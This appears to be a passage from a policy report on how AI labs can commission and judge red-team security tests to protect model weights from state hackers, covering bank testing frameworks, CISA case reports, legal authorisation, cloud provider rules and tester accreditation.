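State units have shown fewer signs of this weakness. The groups behind BRICKSTORM chose network appliances and virtual-machine servers over ordinary Windows computers, and the attackers in Operation Triangulation broke into iPhones.

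The gap between Windows and other systems has started to close. Banks that run entirely in the cloud have created demand for other methods, and in-house teams have worked more on Linux and macOS than most testers have. Testing firms have moved much of their research to cloud systems. A lab may do better with a team that usually tests cloud-based technology companies than with a more famous one that usually tests banks.

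### How regulators test banks

The Bank of England has run threat intelligence-led security tests under its CBEST framework since 2014 (*CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*). The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities can choose to adopt. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for the EU's most important financial institutions. According to ECB (2025) guidance for banks, DORA takes precedence where it differs from TIBER-EU.

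A test under any of these schemes goes roughly as follows:

1. The institution and its regulator agree which services the testers will attack, such as payments, and set "flags", the goals the testers must reach.
2. A threat intelligence company studies who might attack the institution and what they could find out about it, then writes scenarios.
3. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan and attack the institution's live systems. Only a small group of its staff, the control team, knows about the test.
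4. The testers report what they did, and the institution plans its repairs.

The table draws on the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) and the detailed DORA rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenarios | An accredited intelligence company | An outside intelligence company; the head of the control team picks at least three |
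| Length of the attack | Part of a phase of about 14 weeks, which includes planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Help for testers who get stuck | "De-chaining", or a leg-up to the next stage | "Leg-ups", such as an account, a device or information |
| Smallest team | Not fixed | A manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each |

The Bank of England and the ECB both admit that these tests fall short of real attacks. Real attackers may have months to prepare, and they ignore the limits of time, money, ethics and law that bind testers. Leg-ups partly make up for this. Under TIBER-EU, the control team prepares them in advance so that it can quickly provide one if the testers miss a deadline. It should not hand over the flags or switch off security controls, and it must record each leg-up so that readers of the final report can see which steps the testers managed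 alone.

At the end of a CBEST test, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. This opinion is useful, but the testers might be paid to carry out a longer test.

Institutions also choose scenarios in ways that make the tests less like state attacks. Under the EU rules, the head of the control team must consider whether the testers think a scenario is feasible. This avoids wasted effort, but it tends to exclude methods that only a state could use. CBEST also excludes some physical attacks.

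The EU rules allow one of the three scenarios to use methods that no known attacker has used. An AI lab could use this scenario to assume that the attacker has a zero-day in the lab's remote-access gateway, and start the testers behind that gateway. Labs are not financial institutions, but the ECB says organisations in any sector can use TIBER-EU.

### What testers found in 13 assessments

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments, in which state attackers were among those the testers imitated most often. The testers mostly succeeded through ordinary weaknesses. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and on shared drives, and helpdesks failed to check who was calling. Some systems lacked security updates, and poor separation between parts of a network let the testers move further than they should have. The list of exploited weaknesses includes no zero-days.

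These problems are not new. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) had "again" stressed basic security practices. If testers imitating a foreign intelligence service get into a bank with a password from a spreadsheet, the bank learns that many kinds of attacker could do the same. It learns little about how well it would resist a state's rarer methods until it fixes the basics and repeats the test.

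The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. It is hard to judge the testers' skill from these figures, because the Bank did not publish how many attempts failed, how quickly defenders noticed the testers or how many leg-ups the testers received.

The Bank also urges institutions to change testing firms between assessments, because different firms use different methods. The same advice makes sense for a lab, because a new team may reach the weights by a route that an earlier, unsuccessful team never tried.

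### CISA's red-team reports

The American agency CISA describes individual tests in much more detail. Its red team works for the government, so its reports are better evidence of what skilled testers can do with plenty of time than of what a typical private contract buys.

In early 2023, CISA began testing a civilian federal agency under a programme called SILENTSHIELD (CISA, 2024). Its team imitated a long state hacking operation without warning the agency's defenders. The assessment took eight months, according to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024).

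The team used a publicly known flaw to enter an unpatched web server, and separately got into the Windows network with a phishing email. There it found unsecured administrator passwords. The agency noticed nothing for five months, until CISA told it about the test, according to Publicnow (2024). ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* lists weak firewalls, poor separation between networks and excessive trust between systems among the agency's problems. The testers also used those trust relationships to reach a partner organisation's network, which a private team could not have done without the partner's consent.

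Five months is longer than the 122-day median Mandiant found for espionage cases in 2025, and the intrusion might have lasted even longer if CISA had not revealed it. A private team could have used the same methods, but a 12-week attack would have ended after little more than half that time, so the agency would have learned only that it could miss an intruder for three months.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a red-team test that a critical infrastructure organisation had requested. The team's phishing emails failed, but it found a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely, left over from someone else's earlier security testing. From there it took over a domain controller and reached an operator's dashboard for industrial equipment. The defenders had seen signs of the team's early activity but did not act on them quickly enough.

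The forgotten web shell shows that a test can leave an organisation less secure. The DORA rules require testers to remove their backdoors and other malware afterwards. A lab should put the same requirement in its contracts and check that the testers have complied.

CISA chooses which tests to publish, and a test with dramatic failures teaches other organisations more than one where the defenders quickly caught the team. Its reports therefore do not show how often its team succeeds. They also do not show how the team would fare against a lab that has already fixed these basic weaknesses.

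### Person-years and prices

Five testers working full-time for 12 weeks put in 60 person-weeks, or about 1.2 person-years. The table compares this with RAND's attacker categories. Its figures of four months for OC3 and two years for OC5 are assumptions, because RAND gives only "several months" and "several years".

| | People | Time | Person-years | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DORA team | 3 | 12 weeks | 0.7 | €150,000 to €500,000 for a typical DORA test |
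| Larger commercial team | 5 | 12 weeks | 1.2 | Probably towards the top of that range |
| OC3, a major criminal group | 10 | 4 months | 3.3 | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, a standard operation by a leading state group | 100 | 1 year | 100 | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, a top state's priority operation | 1,000 | 2 years | 2,000 | Up to $1 billion |

A criminal group's OC3 operation takes nearly three times as much work as the five-person test, an OC4 operation almost 90 times as much, and an OC5 operation more than 1,700 times as much.

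The price range is only a rough indication, because it comes from BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a compliance guide by a company that does not have to take these tests itself. At $1.16 to the euro, OC4's $10 million is about 17 to 57 times the price of a test. The gap in money is smaller than the gap in person-years, partly because a client pays for the firm's past research, unsold days and profit as well as salaries.

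These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in what the two sides can achieve. RAND's figures are round numbers for hypothetical attackers, not measurements of real operations. A state operation may also need translators, analysts and people to maintain secret servers, while a red team can ask its client how the network works. But even if that help spared the red team 90 percent of the work in an OC4 operation, the remaining ten person-years would be more than eight times what the five testers put in.

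Most state operations are probably much smaller than the largest ones. The leaked figures for GENIE imply roughly one staff member for every four or five hacked machines in full use. One operation may involve dozens of machines, so the figures do not give the effort per target, but they suggest that the NSA did not spend a hundred person-years on every network it entered. A commercial test may come close to the effort a state puts into a routine attack on an ordinary company, but an AI lab is unlikely to be a routine target.

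### Former state operators at private firms

Hiring former state operators could make each person-year of a test more productive, though it does not add person-years. Several security companies have founders from state intelligence agencies. Jay Kaplan and Mark Kuhr left the NSA and in 2013 founded Synack, which sells tests by vetted freelance hackers. Dave Aitel, another NSA veteran, founded Immunity, which sold private testers a collection of exploits. Tamir Pardo, a former head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, co-founded XM Cyber, whose software looks for routes an attacker could take through a network.

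Veterans of Unit 8200 often credit it with teaching them to solve hard problems in small teams at a young age, as much as with any particular hacking method. Such habits are easy to take to a new employer, as is TAO's practice of studying a target's network closely. Someone who has had to hide from a foreign security service may also be better at judging which actions will set off an alarm.

Specific techniques are harder to bring to a commercial job. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, former GCHQ staff commit an offence if they disclose intelligence information from their work without permission, even if the disclosure does no harm. Former NSA staff remain bound by secrecy agreements for life. A former operator therefore cannot teach a classified method to colleagues or explain it in a client's report. Leaked information can remain classified, so a former TAO employee may have to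 be more careful with the Shadow Brokers' files than a tester who never worked for the government.

Former operators lose access to the agency's tools and intercepted messages, and their knowledge ages. Someone who left in 2016, for example, learned to evade the security products of that time. Clients also have trouble checking whether someone described as "former NSA" spent ten years breaking into foreign networks or writing payroll software, because an intelligence agency will not normally describe a person's operations.

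Project Raven is the clearest public case of former operators doing state-level work outside their own government. Reuters reported in 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had helped the United Arab Emirates spy on activists, journalists and other governments. They broke into iPhones with Karma, a tool the Emirates had bought from a foreign supplier. In 2021 three former American operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges over hacking work for the Emirates.

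Project Raven suggests that the operators' skills transferred well. But the Emirates also gave them expensive exploits, years to work and targets who had not agreed to be attacked. An AI lab that hires the same people for 12 weeks gets only their skills. Trenchant's work for governments is similar evidence.

### Whether their tests are better

Neither case shows that former state operators find more weaknesses in a client's network than other good testers. Testing also requires skills that spying does not, such as working safely on live systems and explaining to the client how to fix what went wrong.

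The hiring criteria in the DSIT study do not include service in an intelligence agency. The DORA rules require years of penetration testing and red-team work, so a career in a state unit may not count. RAND wants external testers at SL4 to have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. All three sets of criteria are based on what experts or regulators think makes a good tester, not on a comparison of results.

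Comparing firms' results from ordinary contracts could be misleading. Firms with famous veterans can charge more, so their clients may also buy longer tests and give them more access. If those firms reach their goals more often, the reason could be the extra time and access rather than the veterans' skill.

A lab could run a fairer trial before it signs a large contract. It could build two identical copies of part of its network, plant the same ten weaknesses in each, and give two teams the same two weeks, rules and starting information. If one team found eight weaknesses and the other six, the difference could easily be luck, but luck would be an unlikely explanation if they found nine and three.

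The lab should also count how often its defenders notice each team, since a former state operator's main advantage may be staying hidden. Real weaknesses the teams find by accident would be especially informative, because planted ones test only for problems the lab has already thought of.

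## Laws, contracts and cloud policies that limit testers

A team needs permission from someone entitled to give it before it can attack a system. A lab can give permission for its own systems, but some of what protects its weights may belong to other companies, such as the owner of a data centre where it rents computers.

### How permission makes a test lawful

The main American computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Hired testers use many of the same methods as criminals, so they rely on the owner's permission for legal protection. The permission is normally a signed contract listing the systems they may attack, the methods they may use and the dates of the test.

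In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they misuse data they are entitled to open. A tester who breaks into a server outside the agreed scope may therefore be committing a crime, while one who has permission to open a mailbox and reads more of it than the client wanted has probably only broken the contract. The court did not decide whether a contract alone can close off part of a computer, so a careful firm treats crossing any limit in its contract as a possible crime.

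Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. This is little help to a red team that wants to attack a lab's supplier without permission, because state prosecutors don't have to follow the policy and the supplier could still sue. New AI laws may not help either. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found that ten state bills on frontier AI regulate developers but none protects researchers who use AI to look for flaws.

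Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to gain access to a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Consent has to come from someone entitled to control that access. If a client mistypes an internet address and its testers break into a stranger's server, the testers probably lack the knowledge required for the offence, but they may have to explain the mistake to the police.

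American computer crime law exempts lawfully authorised work by the country's own intelligence agencies, and British ministers can approve warrants for GCHQ's hacking. A foreign state unit gets permission from its own government, and its staff seldom risk arrest under the target country's law unless they travel.

### Britain's planned defence for researchers

British campaigners have argued since January 2020 that the Computer Misuse Act puts security professionals at risk of prosecution, according to Computer Weekly. The government announced plans to reform the Act in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026. People briefed on the proposals told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the new defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. Researchers would also have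 to do the work themselves, be British nationals and hold an accreditation held by only about 300 people, or 0.4 percent of the industry's skilled workforce.

The Home Office said it was still refining the plan. It reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that several countries with less restrictive laws have reported no difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals, and that some British firms already do sensitive research through such countries.

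Reform would change little inside a lab's own network, where a hired team already has consent. It would matter more when the team notices a possible flaw in a supplier's server. Under the plan, the team would have to stop before confirming it, and the supplier might ignore a report without proof.

### What a client cannot authorise

Some of the people DSIT interviewed had tested their clients' suppliers, but only after getting authorisation. A lab can ask for the right to test a supplier when it signs a contract with them. A small software firm that wants the business may agree, but a telephone company with millions of other customers probably won't.

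A lab can let testers attack an employee's work laptop and account, but it has no right to offer them the employee's personal email, home router or spouse's phone. The employee could volunteer, but might find it hard to refuse an employer, and the email provider's rules would still apply. Interviewees told DSIT that regulation helps to prevent such personal targeting. A spy agency might well start with a private account because the lab's security staff can't see it. The lab can set up a dummy private account, put in it the sort of material employees tend to leave in theirs, and find out whether any of it helps the testers get into work systems.

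Other customers of a shared service are also off limits. If testers find a flaw that might open every customer's files on an online storage service, they can create two accounts of their own and try to get from one into the other, provided the service's operator permits it. Success would prove the flaw without exposing a stranger's data.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

It can be hard to tell who has the right to authorise a test. Early on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security company Coalfire got into the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired the company to test its computer systems and buildings. The branch had authorised physical tests at five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026).

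Two men hired to test security in Iowa said they found a door unlocked, closed it so that it locked, and then opened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through a crack, according to Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). An alarm went off, and they waited for the police. Their contract barred them from forcing doors open or tampering with alarm systems.

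Deputies checked the testers' papers. Diaz (2026), the testers' lawyer, writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six officers had already told them they could go when Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and, in less than a minute, decided to jail them. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else could authorise such work.

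Prosecutors charged both men with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. Their client confirmed that it had hired Coalfire but said the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to misdemeanours and dropped them in January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff, and on 21 January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000. Diaz called the dispute a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's courts. The settlement did not resolve which of them had the right to authorise the test.

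The Judicial Branch had kept the test secret from the police to make it realistic. A lab that tests the doors of a rented data centre could easily repeat the mistake, because the landlord, the cloud provider and a guard company may each control part of the building. The lab needs written consent from all of them, and a senior contact at each who can be reached at any hour.

State agents may run less legal risk than commercial testers such as DeMercurio and Wynn, who spent more than six years clearing their names. When Dutch officers caught the four men from Russia's Unit 26165 near the chemical weapons organisation in 2018, the men had diplomatic passports, and the Netherlands sent them home.

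### Taking tools across a border

Testers who work abroad may need an export licence for their tools. About 40 states coordinate their controls on arms and other sensitive goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has covered intrusion tools since 2013. Its list includes products specially designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software, but members agreed exemptions in 2017 for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Each state applies the list through its own law. A firm may need a licence to send its private control software to a colleague overseas, but not to report a flaw to the affected product's maker.

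Some testing firms told DSIT that they respond to export controls by applying for licences, and others by reconsidering which clients to accept. For example, firms that had thought of Hong Kong as independent of China had become less willing to work there. One interviewee suggested sending tools through a less restricted country, which could break the law.

A lab with offices on two continents can avoid some of the delay by hiring a team on each. If it uses one team, it should ask which tools the team will have to leave behind because it lacks a licence, a limit that a state unit does not face.

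### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google allow

Cloud providers share responsibility for security with their customers. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, customers secure their data, user accounts, operating systems and network settings, while Amazon secures its own software and services, according to Cobalt's *What is AWS penetration testing*. The testing rules follow roughly the same division.

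AWS customers don't need approval for penetration tests of resources in their own accounts. They may not test Amazon's own services or any infrastructure outside their account. To run a red-team exercise, simulated phishing or a malware test, they have to send Amazon a request that describes the plan and its risks. Rules can differ between services. For example, AWS bans all customer penetration tests of Connect Customer because of the risk of damage.

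In June 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring approval for tests on its Azure cloud. An outside team needs written authorisation from the customer, and Microsoft won't give it on the customer's behalf. Google Cloud's *Cloud Security FAQ* tells customers that they don't have to announce a test if it affects only their own projects. But Google Cloud forbids customers to test its services for vulnerabilities unless their contract expressly allows it.

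| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tests of the customer's own systems | No approval needed for listed services | No approval needed | No notice needed |
| Tests of the provider's services | Banned | Some allowed, up to the first proof of a flaw | Banned unless the contract allows them |
| Phishing | Simulations need a request | Banned against Microsoft's staff, or against others through its services | Banned through its services |

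Microsoft is the most permissive of the three about testing the barriers between customers. It encourages people to try to break out of some shared containers, which separate customers' programs on the same computer. Testers must stop as soon as they succeed, and they may not explore the internal network, run more code or move to another system.

Those bans cover much of what a state unit would do next. Testers also may not use anyone else's passwords, even ones that have leaked publicly, and may not extract model weights they have no right to access. A lab can still let its team steal the lab's own weights from its own account. But if the team finds a Microsoft engineer's password online, it may not try the password to see what it opens.

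### Following the weights through a rented data centre

Suppose that a lab stores its weights, encrypted, with a cloud provider and runs the model on rented virtual machines. When a machine starts, it proves its identity to the provider's key service, receives a key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of the AI chips. The lab's testers can check who may request the key and whether someone with an engineer's stolen laptop could start such a machine. They can also try to copy the weights from a running machine. Four layers lie wholly or mostly beyond their reach:

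- The software that separates customers. An attacker could rent a machine on the same physical server and try to break through to the lab's. The lab can remove this neighbour by renting whole servers.
- The provider's management systems, which create machines, install updates and control access to keys. Renting whole servers gives no protection here, because the same systems manage those servers too.
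- The hardware and its built-in software, including the small computer in many servers that lets technicians control them remotely. A lab can buy a server of the same model and have testers take it apart. They won't find a change that somebody made only to the provider's machines.
- The building, with its guards, cables and spare parts.

An attacker who controls the cloud provider's management systems might never touch the accounts that the lab has tested. Storm-0558 attacked the State Department this way in 2023, using a key that belonged to the department's cloud provider.

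Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance each year of reaching a lab's model weights through the lab's own systems and, independently, a 10 percent chance through its cloud provider's. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. If a good red team helps the lab halve the risk from its own systems, the total falls to 14.5 percent. Even if the lab's own systems were perfectly secure, the 10 percent risk through the provider would remain. These percentages are invented, and a lab with careless staff may have far more to gain from testing its own accounts.

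### The providers' own red teams

Providers have a fair reason for these limits, because a clumsy attempt to break out of one customer's machine could crash a server that other customers use. They also test their own systems. Microsoft refers Azure customers to its own red teaming and penetration testing of the infrastructure it manages, and AWS describes the testing of Connect Customer as rigorous.

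A cloud provider's own red team could well be better than any team a lab could hire. It can have the source code, permission to attack every layer, and as many years as the provider will pay for. But the lab does not choose the team's targets and normally doesn't see which attacks succeeded or how long the repairs took.

### What bug bounties and audits add

Bug bounties, or rewards for reporting flaws, bring in people the provider does not employ. Microsoft has offered up to $250,000 for a serious flaw in Hyper-V, the software that separates virtual machines on Azure. That is in the range Ablon and Bogart found for the more expensive exploits sold to governments around 2016, so a researcher does not have to be selfless to report such a flaw.

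Outsiders do find serious flaws. In 2021 the security company Wiz discovered a way to get the keys to thousands of customers' databases on Azure's Cosmos DB service. Microsoft fixed the flaw and paid Wiz a $40,000 bounty. The discovery is good evidence that bounties work and that Microsoft's own testers had missed something important. A lab can learn from such reports which barriers have failed before, but it can't conclude much from a lack of reports, because someone who sells a flaw to a government will keep quiet about it.

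Audit reports can also give customers useful information about a cloud provider's security. In a common type called SOC 2, an accounting firm examines whether the provider's security measures worked as described, often over six to 12 months. A customer can usually read the report if it signs a confidentiality agreement. It may learn how the provider controls entry to its buildings and how promptly it removes former employees' access, but not whether a skilled intruder could get round those measures.

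Reports from FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services, can be more informative. In its 2022 guidance on penetration tests, FedRAMP told independent assessors to try to get from one customer's area into another's and into the provider's management systems. Those are two of the layers that a lab cannot test for itself. A lab considering a FedRAMP-approved provider should ask to see the results.

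The lab should also ask the provider whether its red team has started a test from a customer's machine on a server with AI chips in the past year, how far the team got, who noticed, and when the provider fixed what the team found. The lab would have to trust the answers, though Microsoft's long delay in correcting its account of Storm-0558 is a reason not to trust them completely. It would also have to trust, largely without proof, that the provider has vetted its staff properly and that no undetected intruder is in its systems.

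### Testing together

Under DORA, a European bank's contracts for cloud services that support its critical functions must require the provider to cooperate in threat-led tests. If a test might harm the provider's other customers, the provider can hire an outside tester itself for a pooled test of several banks, directed by one of them. AI labs have no such legal right, but a lab that spends billions on computing can negotiate for it. A small lab could join with other customers, as banks do in pooled tests.

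In 2023, Google and Intel published a joint security review, a good example of cooperation between a customer and its supplier. Google buys Intel's processors and rents them out in its cloud. Specialists from both companies spent nine months examining TDX, an Intel feature meant to protect a cloud customer's data in memory even from the cloud provider, and confirmed ten security problems. Google's team could study the source code and question the engineers who designed the feature, which outsiders normally can't do. The review covered one component, so it could not show whether an intruder could get through a working data centre.

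A lab and its provider could get closer to that by setting aside a few racks with the same chips, software and settings as the live system, but with no other customers. The provider could add a separate copy of its management systems, and the lab could load a dummy file the same size as its weights. The testers would then have permission to attack every layer without endangering anyone else's data. They would miss mistakes that exist only in the live system, such as an old account that nobody closed, so the provider's own team would have to look for those.

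## Accreditation as evidence of tester skill

Buyers of security testing find firms hard to judge, so many look for accreditation, meaning that an outside body has checked a firm or a person against a set standard. RAND accepts an accredited tester at SL2 but wants an elite one from SL3 upwards. Britain has two long-established accreditation schemes, CREST and CHECK.

### CREST's firms and examinations

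CREST is a non-profit body that accredits security firms and separately examines the people who work for them. More than 70 organisations joined in 2024, taking its membership past 400, according to CREST (2025). Before CREST admits a firm, it reviews the firm's testing methods, staff vetting and handling of client data. Members and their consultants also accept CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024), which covers competence, clients' interests, ethics and sanctions. CREST uses the code in its investigations.

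A firm can belong to CREST even if some of its testers have not passed an exam. For CBEST tests of financial institutions, the Bank of England accredits testing firms itself. Each firm must belong to CREST and employ people with two red-team certificates, one for specialists and one for managers. A bank must tell its regulator if it suspects that underqualified staff are doing important parts of the work.

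Candidates for the specialist certificate attack a practice network, using a pack of threat intelligence about the target and the attacker they should imitate. CREST divides the exam as follows:

| Part | Time | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 1 hour | 40 out of 60 |
| Written scenario | 2 hours | 80 out of 120 |
| Attack on the practice network | 3 hours, shared with the next part | 120 out of 180 |
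| Tradecraft and staying hidden | Shared with the attack | 60 out of 120 |

The manager exam has no practical part. According to CREST, candidates sit two three-hour written papers, with 60 multiple-choice questions, four long questions and a scenario at a heavily regulated organisation. They need to know, for example, computer crime law and how to stop an implant from harming a client's live systems. CREST's *CCRTM FAQs* gives a fee of £1,600 plus tax. Both certificates last three years.

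Specialists also used to need a current certificate in testing ordinary networks. CREST explained at the time that the red-team exam did not assess those core skills. The present exam has no entry requirements, so a lab should ask whether a certified specialist also holds the network certificate.

Experience may be a stricter filter than the exams. Pen Test Partners, a testing firm, writes that the certified people on a CBEST test must have 14,000 hours of penetration testing experience and 4,000 hours of experience testing financial institutions. At 1,750 working hours a year, 14,000 hours is eight years. The firm adds that fewer than 50 people in Britain had qualified at last count. Its account is undated and uses the exams' old names, so the rule may have changed.

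### CHECK and its professional titles

The NCSC runs CHECK for government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure operators that need penetration tests, according to its *CHECK penetration testing*. An AI lab outside those groups can still hire a CHECK member firm.

The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets rules for firms, testers, methods and reports. Each firm names people who answer to the NCSC for the service and its technical quality. Every tester must hold at least SC clearance, a level of British government vetting that allows access to secret material. The team must look for all obvious weaknesses within the agreed scope, remove what it leaves behind as far as possible, and recommend a solution for each weakness it finds.

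Testers also need a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders had to hold at least the Principal title by 31 March 2025, and team members at least the Practitioner title by 31 March 2026. Anyone who missed their deadline cannot work under CHECK until they obtain the title, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*.

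CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* says that holders of the titles must also keep a valid technical certificate, which means passing a recognised exam every three years. They are expected to do 75 hours of professional development over the same period. The leader of a test must have qualified in the relevant discipline, either infrastructure or web applications.

CHECK's rules suit an open test better than a covert one. The firm and its customer must stay in contact so that both know which tests are under way, and the firm has to discuss any extra tool with the customer before using it.

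NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) says that the NCSC samples member firms' work at random and checks their creditworthiness and certain criminal convictions, but does not guarantee that hiring a member is free of security risk. The NCSC has not assessed any member's ability to research specialist technology, such as industrial control systems, and it tells buyers to verify such claims themselves. A lab that runs its own software on thousands of AI chips should likewise verify a firm's claims that it can test such systems.

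### What a three-hour attack can measure

Someone who passes the specialist exam can break into a company network with standard tools, avoid some alarms and explain the risks in writing. Certification therefore rules out firms that sell little more than an automated scan, if the certified people do the work. Members also have a reason to follow the code of conduct, because a firm that CREST expels can no longer run CBEST tests. Conduct matters to a lab because a careless or dishonest tester near the model weights could do as much harm as an intruder.

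The practical exam is too short to show whether a candidate would stay disciplined for months, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did. It lasts less than 1 percent of the roughly 480 hours that one tester works on a 12-week attack.

CREST grades stealth by what its detection systems pick up, and a candidate can lose half of the stealth marks and still pass. In a real intrusion, one alarm may be enough to expose the attackers, as when FireEye's staff noticed an extra phone on an employee's account. The syllabus covers evading "common enterprise monitoring solutions", so a pass is weak evidence that someone could hide from a security team that regularly hunts state hackers.

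The exam does not require original research either, so a candidate who has never found a zero-day could get the same mark as one who finds them. CREST puts everything a candidate needs on the exam machines, including Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for controlling implants. CREST's summary of the syllabus covers Windows networks in detail, along with cloud services, but does not mention attacks on Linux, which runs most AI clusters.

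Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of candidates are good enough to imitate a state unit, and that the exam passes 90 percent of them and 40 percent of the rest. Out of 100 candidates, 27 good ones and 28 others would pass, so the certificate would raise the chance that a tester is good enough from 30 to 49 percent. That improvement would be worth having, but a lab that assumed every certified tester was good enough would still be wrong about half the time. If every firm bidding for the work employs certified testers, the certificate cannot help the lab choose between them.

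### The leaked exam notes

An exam also measures skill less well if candidates know its contents in advance. In August 2020, documents with the branding of NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. They included multiple-choice questions with answers, according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. One file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

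CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that the investigator interviewed 22 people and identified 25 files of concern among about 400. CREST concluded that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, some NCC staff and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and another person had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC "vicariously responsible" as their employer and imposed new security and process requirements, but did not expel the firm.

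CREST found no anomalies suggesting that NCC's candidates had gained an advantage, and nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021). NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and stressed that there was no evidence it had known about or condoned the breaches.

Outsiders cannot check how thoroughly the investigator looked for an advantage, because CREST withheld the full report. According to The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), CREST said it had promised confidentiality to the people who gave evidence. The decision helped earn it a nomination for "most epic fail" at the Pwnie Awards, the security industry's satirical prizes. The pass rates might not show whether the notes helped a few candidates a little.

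The leaked notes were about exams for network and web testers, not the red-team certificates, and CREST later updated the exams. The affair is therefore only weak evidence against the certificates testers hold today.

### Do certified testers find more?

No well-known public study has examined whether certified testers find more weaknesses than uncertified ones. The NCSC is in a good position to do such a study, at least for firms, because CHECK members must send it their reports on systems classified below secret, and it uses them to assess the quality of the work. But it shares each assessment only with the firm concerned.

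The closest evidence comes from a 2013 study of code review, in which Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to search the code of a small web application for security flaws. None of them found all the known flaws, and those with more experience were not reliably better. Most were not professional attackers, and reading code is only part of a tester's job, but the result is a reason to doubt that credentials predict performance.

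The testers and managers interviewed for DSIT generally approved of certification but were sceptical about the growing number of courses. Some said having to repeat exams every two or three years puts skilled people off regulated work. If so, a lab that insists on certificates may exclude some of the testers it most wants.

### Published flaws and hacking contests

A lab can instead look at flaws that a firm's testers have found and published. These flaws are direct evidence of original research, which the exams do not measure. The number of flaws matters less than where they were. One flaw in the software that separates virtual machines is better evidence for a lab's purposes than 50 in obscure website plug-ins.

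A short publication list is weak evidence that a firm lacks skill. Firms told DSIT that they release only some of their in-house tools, often after a delay. Other firms publish partly to build a reputation and attract staff. A lab could ask to see unpublished work under a confidentiality agreement.

Contest results are harder to exaggerate. At Pwn2Own, competitors win money by using zero-days to break into up-to-date products in front of the organisers. Two companies that sell security tests, DEVCORE and the Dutch firm Computest, were in a three-way tie for first place in April 2021. The May 2025 contest in Berlin was the first with a category for AI software, where the targets included Nvidia programs for running AI models. Competitors demonstrated 28 new flaws at that contest, seven of them in the AI category.

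Pwn2Own competitors choose their target, can prepare for months and do not have to hide. Success is good evidence that a team can build exploits, but little evidence that it can move quietly through a network. In capture-the-flag contests, teams solve puzzles designed to have a solution.

### References and old reports

The EU rules for threat-led tests require outside testers to provide at least five references from earlier work, detailed CVs and copies of their certificates, according to the European Commission. A former client can tell a lab whether the testers worked safely and explained their findings well, but usually not what they missed. A lab would learn more by asking whether a later team, or a real intruder, found something the first team should have caught.

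Firms applying to join CHECK submit two recent test reports written by a proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme. A lab could ask for the same, with the clients' details removed. A past report shows how the testers reasoned and what they tried when their first idea failed. It is better evidence than a well-written bid, which DSIT's interviewees said AI had made easy to produce.

### Trials with planted weaknesses

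A trial on copies of the lab's network with planted weaknesses gives the most direct evidence of testers' skill. Vulnerability researchers and former state operators can take part even if they have never sat a CREST exam. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks, a sixth of the 36 that the smallest DORA team spends on a 12-week attack, so a lab could afford to pay two or three firms to take part.

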